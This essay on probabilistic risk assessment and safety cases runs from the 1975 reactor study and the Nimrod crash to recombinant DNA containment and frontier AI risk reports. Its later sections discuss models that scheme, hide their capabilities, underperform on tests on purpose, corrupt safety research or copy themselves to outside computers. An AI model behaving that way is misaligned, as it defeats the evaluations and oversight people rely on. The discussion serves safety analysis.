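An event tree also covers only the accidents that somebody thought to include. Rasmussen's team conceded that it could not prove its list was complete, but thought its systematic search was unlikely to have missed anything important.

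### The estimate and its critics

With 100 reactors running, a rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years means one every 200 years. The study gave its accident probabilities an error band of a factor of five either way. It predicted that most core melts would kill nobody, and put the chance of the largest accident it considered, with 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion. The executive summary compared these risks with more familiar ones and said that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw their value for public relations.

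The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000, which was higher than officials had expected. They were used to hearing "one in a million". Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the total risk than the dramatic accidents that regulators had required reactors to withstand.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bands were "greatly understated". Data on many components were sparse, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and nobody had a good way to quantify common-cause failures. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added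 as little risk as the study claimed. Other flaws made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had in 1975 when a fire disabled safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

Lewis agreed on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the study's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by a factor of less than four.

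Lewis and colleagues still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The NRC largely agreed in a policy statement of 18 January 1979, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

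Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. A summary in the online document archive The Black Vault describes the radioactive releases as small, with no detectable effect on anyone's health.

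The accident combined a small leak with human error. The 1975 study had ranked both as important, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short NRC history, credits the accident with rescuing the study's method. By 1982 the agency's chairman was calling the method important to licensing reviews and new designs, and the NRC now uses such calculations alongside engineering judgement. The study's ranking of accidents could be useful even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful, because an error that makes every path to an accident look ten times safer does not change their order.

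### Comparing the estimate with the later record

American commercial reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. At the study's rate, we would expect an average of 0.25 melts in that time and a 22% chance of at least one, so the accident does not show that the estimate was wrong. The record does not confirm the estimate either, because one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate between about one in 900 and one in 200,000 per reactor-year. The reactors have also changed, partly because of the accident, so the later record comes from machines somewhat different from those the study assessed.

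The worldwide record seems to fit the study's estimate less well. Reactors of all kinds have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, in which the study's rate predicts about one core melt. At least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. This is not a strict test, because the study did not cover Chernobyl's design or Japanese sites. But Fukushima illustrates what worried the reviewers. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators, so three cores melted from a common cause.

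### Allowing for a flawed argument

An error band covers uncertainty about the numbers in a calculation. It usually leaves out the possibility that the whole argument is wrong, which is the subject of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They wrote partly in response to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, a safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters to a decision-maker is

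P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Say a report calculates the risk as one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation would barely change it. A second, independent argument for safety would help more, because both arguments would then have to be flawed for the safety case to fail.

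The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The other input, the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues do not expect anyone to know it accurately. But crude values are enough to show that a very small calculated risk should not be taken at face value.

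These doubts matter more when the calculated risk is smaller. The same two doubts would add only 2% to the reactor study's estimate of one in 20,000 for a core melt, but they would raise its estimate of one in a billion for 3,300 deaths a thousandfold. General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion for a failed shutdown is even more sensitive to such doubts. Someone who was 99.9% sure of the company's analysis, and accepted the AEC staff's estimate of one in 1,000 in case that analysis was wrong, would have put the chance at about one in a million, some 400 million times General Electric's figure.

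### Quantitative models of AI risk

Researchers are now trying to do for AI what Rasmussen's team did for reactors. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take the reactor study as an inspiration but warn that its methods need a lot of adaptation to fit AI well. Fault trees require engineers to list the ways a system can fail, and general-purpose AI in an open-ended setting can fail in ways nobody has listed. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on what good practice would be.

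One of the most detailed attempts so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack by criminals and spies who use AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. An attacker has to complete several steps in turn, so the chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step given success at the one before. This avoids treating the steps as independent.

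Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using case studies and reports on past attacks. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, and they covered only one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized company and demand a ransom. That one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them.

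The model combines the experts' answers by simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, so the result reflects disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test problems became harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Because the four factors are multiplied together, even modest disagreements matter. If one expert's estimate for each factor is double another's, their total will be 16 times as high.

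For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts. They compared its estimates with human ones on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. Most of the results therefore depend on a model that gave much lower answers than people did in the only scenario where they compared the two.

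The AI available in autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing emails sent by amateurs. The modelled risk fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think the fall is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some of the rare, very costly attacks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but say that publishing them lets experts pinpoint their disagreements.

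Loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer direct or stop, is harder to divide into steps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees and event trees but instead uses a method that maps who is supposed to control what, then identifies how an instruction, or the lack of one, could be unsafe. The map can reveal a weak point, such as a monitor whose warnings reach nobody with the authority to act, without assigning it a probability.

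Other researchers ask experts for the final probability instead of modelling it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Assuming no additional precautions, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the risks, including 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical precautions, the average stayed above 10% for five risks. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a less tangible harm on the scale of a civilization, so two experts who gave the same number may have had very different events in mind.

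Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion, but not whether that opinion is correct.

The survey also does not show how the risks combine. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. If they largely overlap, as misuse of AI weapons and dangerous capabilities do, the overall chance could be little more than 20%. As with the two pumps, the answer depends on causes that the experts were not asked to map.

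### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The most disputed numbers are probabilities that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no sound way to estimate them. Insurers can predict car accidents from past ones, but there is no set of similar past events for extinction by AI. Nobody has observed a giant asteroid hitting the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that relates size to frequency. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe their estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

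Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, put it at least 100 times lower than that. *Why They Disagree* (2025) suggests that such disputes are mostly about how the world works. It classes about 40% of the premises at the root of disagreements over existential risk as causal models, 26% as forecasts and only 11% as value judgements.

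Narayanan and Kapoor show why comparing track records fails as a way to decide which forecasters to trust about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second will overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score.

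Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts the release of open AI models disadvantages people who would have benefited from them, and owes those people a better justification than a guess. They do not object to companies using forecasts privately. Their argument is also weaker against the ransomware model, because ransomware attacks are common and researchers can check at least the model's baseline against real losses.

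In reply, Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) argues that all policymakers already rely on estimates, and that calling a risk "negligible" is just a vaguer one. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that forecasts are useful for tracking how opinion changes with the evidence. The site's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while news articles were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast did well on a question that was settled within three months, but that is little evidence of how well forecasts of extinction would do. Hickman's suggestion to look for precursors is more useful here, because people who disagree about extinction can still make testable predictions about, say, a major AI-enabled cyberattack.

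Hickman's main point is right in one respect: a decision about a safeguard can imply an estimate of the risk, even if no official has written down a number. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. A government that rejects it as poor value is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1%. But the available estimates may still be unreliable.

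How much the dispute matters depends on the policy. A cheap safeguard worth having even if the risk were one in a million is easy to defend on most of the tournament's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. A costly restriction that is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1% is harder to settle, because the AI experts' median forecast of 3% is above that threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it.

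## Arguing that a system is safe: the Nimrod aircraft and AI safety cases

A developer that can't put a reliable number on a risk can still write down its reasons for thinking a system is safe enough. A safety case sets out those reasons as a structured argument, backed by evidence, about one system in one stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and the country's railways, offshore oil industry and armed forces followed later. The regulator sets a goal instead of prescribing a design, and the operator has to show that it has been met.

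### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this model can't help a novice make a biological weapon". The claim is too vague to test until the writer specifies which version of the model it covers, who may use it, with what tools and for how long. The writer then divides the top claim into sub-claims that, if all true, would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a defeater. A careful writer looks for defeaters and either answers each one or admits that it is unresolved.

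Take an imaginary model. The top claim is that it does not significantly raise a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. The context is that the developer will run the model on its own servers for the next 12 months, and that users can't retrain it. A novice is someone with an undergraduate science degree at most and no experience of handling dangerous organisms. The argument needs four sub-claims:

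| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, a novice would almost certainly fail | Specialists' accounts of past attempts | The specialists overlooked an easier route |
| Testers saw everything the model can do | They switched off its refusals and gave it search tools | The model underperformed on purpose, or users will find better prompts |
| The model doesn't help novices with harmless laboratory tasks | A trial with 100 volunteers, half using the model and half a search engine | The trial was too small or too short to detect the help |
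| Results on harmless tasks carry over to weapons (the weakest link) | Specialists' opinion that the tasks are equally hard | The model helps most with steps that the harmless tasks leave out |

A larger trial would put a tighter bound on how often novices succeed with the model's help. But no trial can show that harmless tasks are a good substitute for building a weapon, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build one. That sub-claim is the weakest because it rests on opinion alone.

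Suppose we are 70% sure of it and 95% sure of each of the others. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.7 × 0.95³, or about 60%. Making the other three certain would raise this only to 70%, so more work on them would help little. If the argument fails, the developer loses this reason for thinking the model safe, but the model may still be safe. As with the reactor calculations, the remaining risk depends on how bad things could be if the argument is wrong.

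Developers can no longer make this argument for some of their models. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its Mythos Preview model, the model has probably crossed the company's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible", but it now relies on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, rather than on the model's lack of knowledge.

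### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) recounts that two alarms went off within 90 seconds of the end of mid-air refuelling. A fire was burning in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board.

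Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating the accident for the Ministry of Defence and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a duct carrying hot air. The aircraft's safety case had been completed only the year before the accident. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the Nimrod, did the first two phases, and a project team at the ministry did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

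Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose this when it handed over the work in 2004. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

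His explanation was that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Unlike a new AI model, the Nimrod had a track record, but they misread it in two ways.

The first was to treat three decades of flying as the record of one unchanging aircraft. Engineers had fitted the hot duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. From the late 1990s, the air force flew the ageing aircraft much harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. A Nimrod's record on sea patrol in 1975 was therefore poor evidence of how safely one could refuel in mid-air over Helmand in 2006.

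The second mistake was to count crashes and overlook near misses. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and each leak that didn't touch anything hot made leaks seem more normal. In November 2004, with four months of work left on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

Confidence in the record also changed the purpose of the safety case. When everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, a hazard marked "Open" looks like unfinished paperwork rather than a gap in the argument that the aircraft is safe. The method had identified the fatal hazard, as number H73, but BAE Systems left it open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable".

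BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is a fair point about the cause, because the inquiry had little wreckage to examine and could name only the most probable one. But uncertainty about the cause does not excuse a safety case that left hazards unassessed.

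Haddon-Cave considered safety cases "invaluable", but he wanted the armed forces to write their own, with help from the crews, and to keep them short. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to find that it is. He thought the claim to defend was that "the risks are controlled". Witnesses at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already complained of safety cases written by outside consultants and of auditors who focused on paper trails. Safety cases can still be very long. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* puts the length of an offshore safety case at 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers it is meant to protect will ever read one.

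### Safety cases for frontier models

Two papers brought safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. In March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers justify each deployment with a safety case arguing that it won't cause a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one. If a model is too capable for people to judge, the developer might defer to AI advisers already judged trustworthy.

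In October Marie Buhl and colleagues made a similar argument that covered a broader range of harms. They thought developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but would probably need research breakthroughs to write them for future systems. They acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

UK AISI took up the idea the same year. *Safety cases at AISI* set out a plan to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, concentrating on loss of control. It noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for highly capable models and that Google DeepMind had included a "safety case with red team validation". AISI researchers have since helped write several sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model can't give significant help with cyberattacks.

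Anthropic made the first full attempts at safety cases for models in use, which it called risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They described the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its own policy. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted drafts and agreed with the conclusion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later model, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

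Anthropic now follows much the same order for each danger it covers: the threat, the models and their capabilities, the safeguards, and an overall rating. The section on misaligned models in its August 2026 report is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one, with numbered claims that support one another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) goes through the claims one at a time. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and claims that covering these is enough. Zvi doubts this. If the company designed its defences with those eight in mind, their success against the eight is weak evidence that they would work against a ninth. Rasmussen's team had the same difficulty with its event trees.

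### Criticism from safety engineers

Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommended safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. This analogy holds only if AI developers also adopt what makes safety cases work in those industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that developers mostly haven't done so far. All three work at the University of York, where other researchers had warned about bad safety cases before Haddon-Cave did.

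Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers start the safety case too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin it when they begin the design, and revise it until the aircraft or plant is retired. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for release, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that testing is only one check among several.

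They also find gaps in the arguments. In a safety case template for cyberattacks, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel attack is followed directly by test results, with no explanation of why they support it. The equivalent in the imaginary case above would be leaving out the sub-claim that harmless tasks are a good substitute, which was the weakest part of the argument.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start by listing hazards. Developers would then try to eliminate each hazard, reduce what they can't eliminate, and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For biological weapons, a developer might remove dangerous material from the training data. Some would remain, so the developer would also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add further guardrails because that training is imperfect. A named "risk owner" would then accept the remaining risk or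 pay for more work. A hazard log would record each decision, and the safety case would draw on the log.

This would make it easier to see who decided what, and would encourage developers to think about danger before training a model. But they would still depend on tests almost as much. An aircraft designer who chooses a thicker wing spar can calculate how much stronger the wing will be, while a developer who filters training data has to test the model to find out what difference the filtering made. The Nimrod's managers also had a numbered list of hazards and a team responsible for accepting them, but they still accepted the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

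Extinction is also hard to fit into a risk assessment. Assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and if the severity seems infinite, even a tiny probability is intolerable. Feakins and colleagues suggest a principle from British safety law, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, an operator may stop reducing a risk once further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the principle helps only if somebody first puts a finite value on extinction.

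Feakins and colleagues disagree with Haddon-Cave about what safety cases should be called. They also object to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators review risk cases alongside safety cases. They argue that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

### Whether any evidence could be strong enough

More fundamentally, there may be no evidence good enough to support a safety case for very capable models, however well the case is written. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to work out how much evidence a developer would need. He asks what it would take to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe to 0.25% for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work.

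His calculation concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. He supposes that the early evidence turns out well and lowers the probability of scheming to 3%, which he thinks has only about a 15% chance of happening. The calculation treats a scheming model as a catastrophe unless something stops it. Evidence changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the model were safe than if it were scheming. A probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, and 0.25% is odds of 1 to 399, so

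required likelihood ratio = (3/97) ÷ (1/399) ≈ 12

Greenblatt puts it at 13. With either figure, the developer needs a result that a safe model would produce at least 12 times as often as a scheming model would.

Ordinary tests fall far short of that because a schemer would try to pass them. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a schemer passes it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so a pass lowers the probability of scheming from 3% to 2.4%. Passing twelve such tests would be enough if the results were independent, but a schemer that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

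The answer depends heavily on the starting point. From 20%, the developer needs a ratio of about 100, while someone who starts at 0.2% is already below the limit and needs no further evidence. The limit matters too. Going from 3% to 1% takes a ratio of only about 3. Neither number comes from a track record, so Greenblatt's estimates have the same weakness as the extinction forecasts. But the argument holds without his exact figures as long as the starting probability is well above the limit and a schemer could usually pass the tests.

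Anthropic's August report has a similar problem. In it, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Zvi points out that the evidence comes largely from evaluations, where a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to hide them. On the longer term, UK AISI's alignment team wrote in its May 2025 research agenda that no known technical safeguard is reliable for AI beyond human level.

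Greenblatt also expects that a company unable to make a convincing safety case would go ahead anyway, because a pause could last years and lose the company its place in the industry. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that asking for safety cases would then mostly produce bad ones. Researchers told to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, as Haddon-Cave saw happen in the armed forces. Greenblatt would rather companies publish the evidence for and against danger, including incidents and broken commitments, and let outsiders with no financial stake comment on it.

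Greenblatt also sets out the main objection to his proposal. When evidence is scarce, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose. A developer that has to show its model is safe will fail and should stop, but it will carry on if its critics have to show that the model is dangerous. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he doesn't expect "that safety case was poorly done" to persuade anyone to stop them. He would include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

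The better reply to his doubts is that even an unconvincing safety case shows readers what it depends on. AISI's alignment team writes sketches of safety cases to find gaps in current methods, which it can then give to researchers as well-defined problems. Outsiders can look for gaps in a company's argument in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger of its models automating AI research. Anthropic published its argument as well as its rating, which gave METR much more to criticise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, because the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's own research had shown how unreliable such surveys can be. METR also pointed out that the argument left out the harm AI could do by speeding up research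 before fully automating it.

An assumption that nobody wrote down is harder for readers to spot. The same February report rated the risk from biological weapons as very low, partly because of the filters that block dangerous answers. But the filters were off for the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised the February rating from very low to low, and said it now thought similar unknown problems were more likely. The February report did not cover the contractors' platforms, so it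 had no sub-claim about them for a reviewer to question.

For the August report, Anthropic asked the model Mythos 5 to compare the draft's misalignment section with the company's internal records. The review, which took 24 minutes, described part of the text as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the company for redacting all of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them alongside the report. The trust that helps oversee the company could also have demanded a review by outsiders, but had not.

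## Containment levels: from recombinant DNA to Anthropic's safety levels

A developer has to make a new safety case for each system. Regulators can save some of that work by sorting activities into a few levels of danger and setting the safeguards for each level in advance. Biologists built such a scheme in the 1970s for recombinant DNA experiments that nobody had yet done, and Anthropic borrowed its form in 2023 for future AI models.

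### The pause on gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg couldn't say, and he postponed the experiment. Within two years researchers had found a much easier way to splice DNA, and many more laboratories could soon try such experiments.

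In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were relying on judgement because there were few data on the hazard. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause.

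About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the containment of each experiment to a guess at its hazard, and to rule out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American university research in biomedicine, turned the agreement into detailed rules in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on strains of *E. coli* that were progressively less able to survive outside a laboratory. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory.

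The levels involved a lot of guesswork. A biologist who wanted to clone random pieces of monkey DNA needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, while frog DNA generally needed only P2 and EK2. The levels used evolutionary distance as a proxy for danger, on the reasoning that DNA from our closer relatives was more likely to contain viruses that could infect us. This was plausible, but nobody had measured it.

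### Why NIH could relax its rules

A team led by two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the original fear by splicing the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. At worst, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Specialists in infectious disease had meanwhile concluded that K-12, the strain most laboratories used, was too weak to start an epidemic even with foreign genes in it. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't edit out, so many of the feared genes would not have worked in bacteria.

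In January 1979 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some completely, and it relaxed the rules further over the next few years. The strict initial rules had delayed some researchers by a few years, but they meant that nobody had to assume the hazard was small before there was evidence.

This worked partly because researchers could test the hazard itself. The mouse experiment was a much smaller burden than holding up a whole field, and its result stayed valid because K-12 remained essentially the same organism. Few laboratories had the necessary skills in 1974, so a letter could reach nearly all of them. NIH could also put pressure on universities by withdrawing their grants. It had no such leverage over private companies, although many said they would follow the rules voluntarily.

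In 1977, when the rules were still new, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH's advisers had approved but its director had not yet certified. The group later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The people who wrote the rules had seen two-stage approval as an extra precaution, but it also made it possible for researchers to treat the first stage as permission.

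The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda. Their containment levels were meant to prevent accidents by well-intentioned people, and did little to stop anyone who wanted to cause harm.

### From microbes to model capabilities

In 1984 American health agencies published the biosafety levels that laboratories still use, which run from 1 for harmless microbes to 4 for viruses such as Ebola. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on them in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy was the first safety framework published by a major AI company. Such frameworks set out which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards.

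| Level | Biosafety level: typical microbe | AI Safety Level in 2023: typical model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One that doesn't make healthy adults ill | A chess program |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | A chatbot with early signs of dangerous knowledge, but no more useful than a search engine |
| 3 | Tuberculosis | One that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own to a limited degree |
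| 4 | Ebola | Not yet defined |

The policy committed Anthropic to applying stricter safeguards before going further if a model reached a certain capability. In a post explaining its later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what models at those levels could do.

Anthropic's safety levels are less like biosafety levels than their numbering suggests. Tuberculosis is at level 3 because doctors have seen for generations how it spreads and kills. When Anthropic defined its own level 3, no model had yet shown the capabilities it described, so the scheme was closer to the NIH rules of 1976, in which the levels were guesses. A level 3 laboratory also has to keep a germ from escaping by accident, while Anthropic's safeguards have to stop people who deliberately try to get around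 them or steal the model's weights.

A developer also has to test a model to find out what it can do, whereas a laboratory knows which microbe it has ordered. The model may already have crossed a threshold by the time anyone checks. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for testing every three months and for a safety buffer, so that the company would have warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous.

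That proved hard to carry out. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late, and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company said it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made tests worse. It also redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, with separate "capability thresholds" to determine when a model needed them.

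### The level 3 decision

Anthropic first used the level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had already begun preparing them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed the safeguards but that near-future models might increasingly need them.

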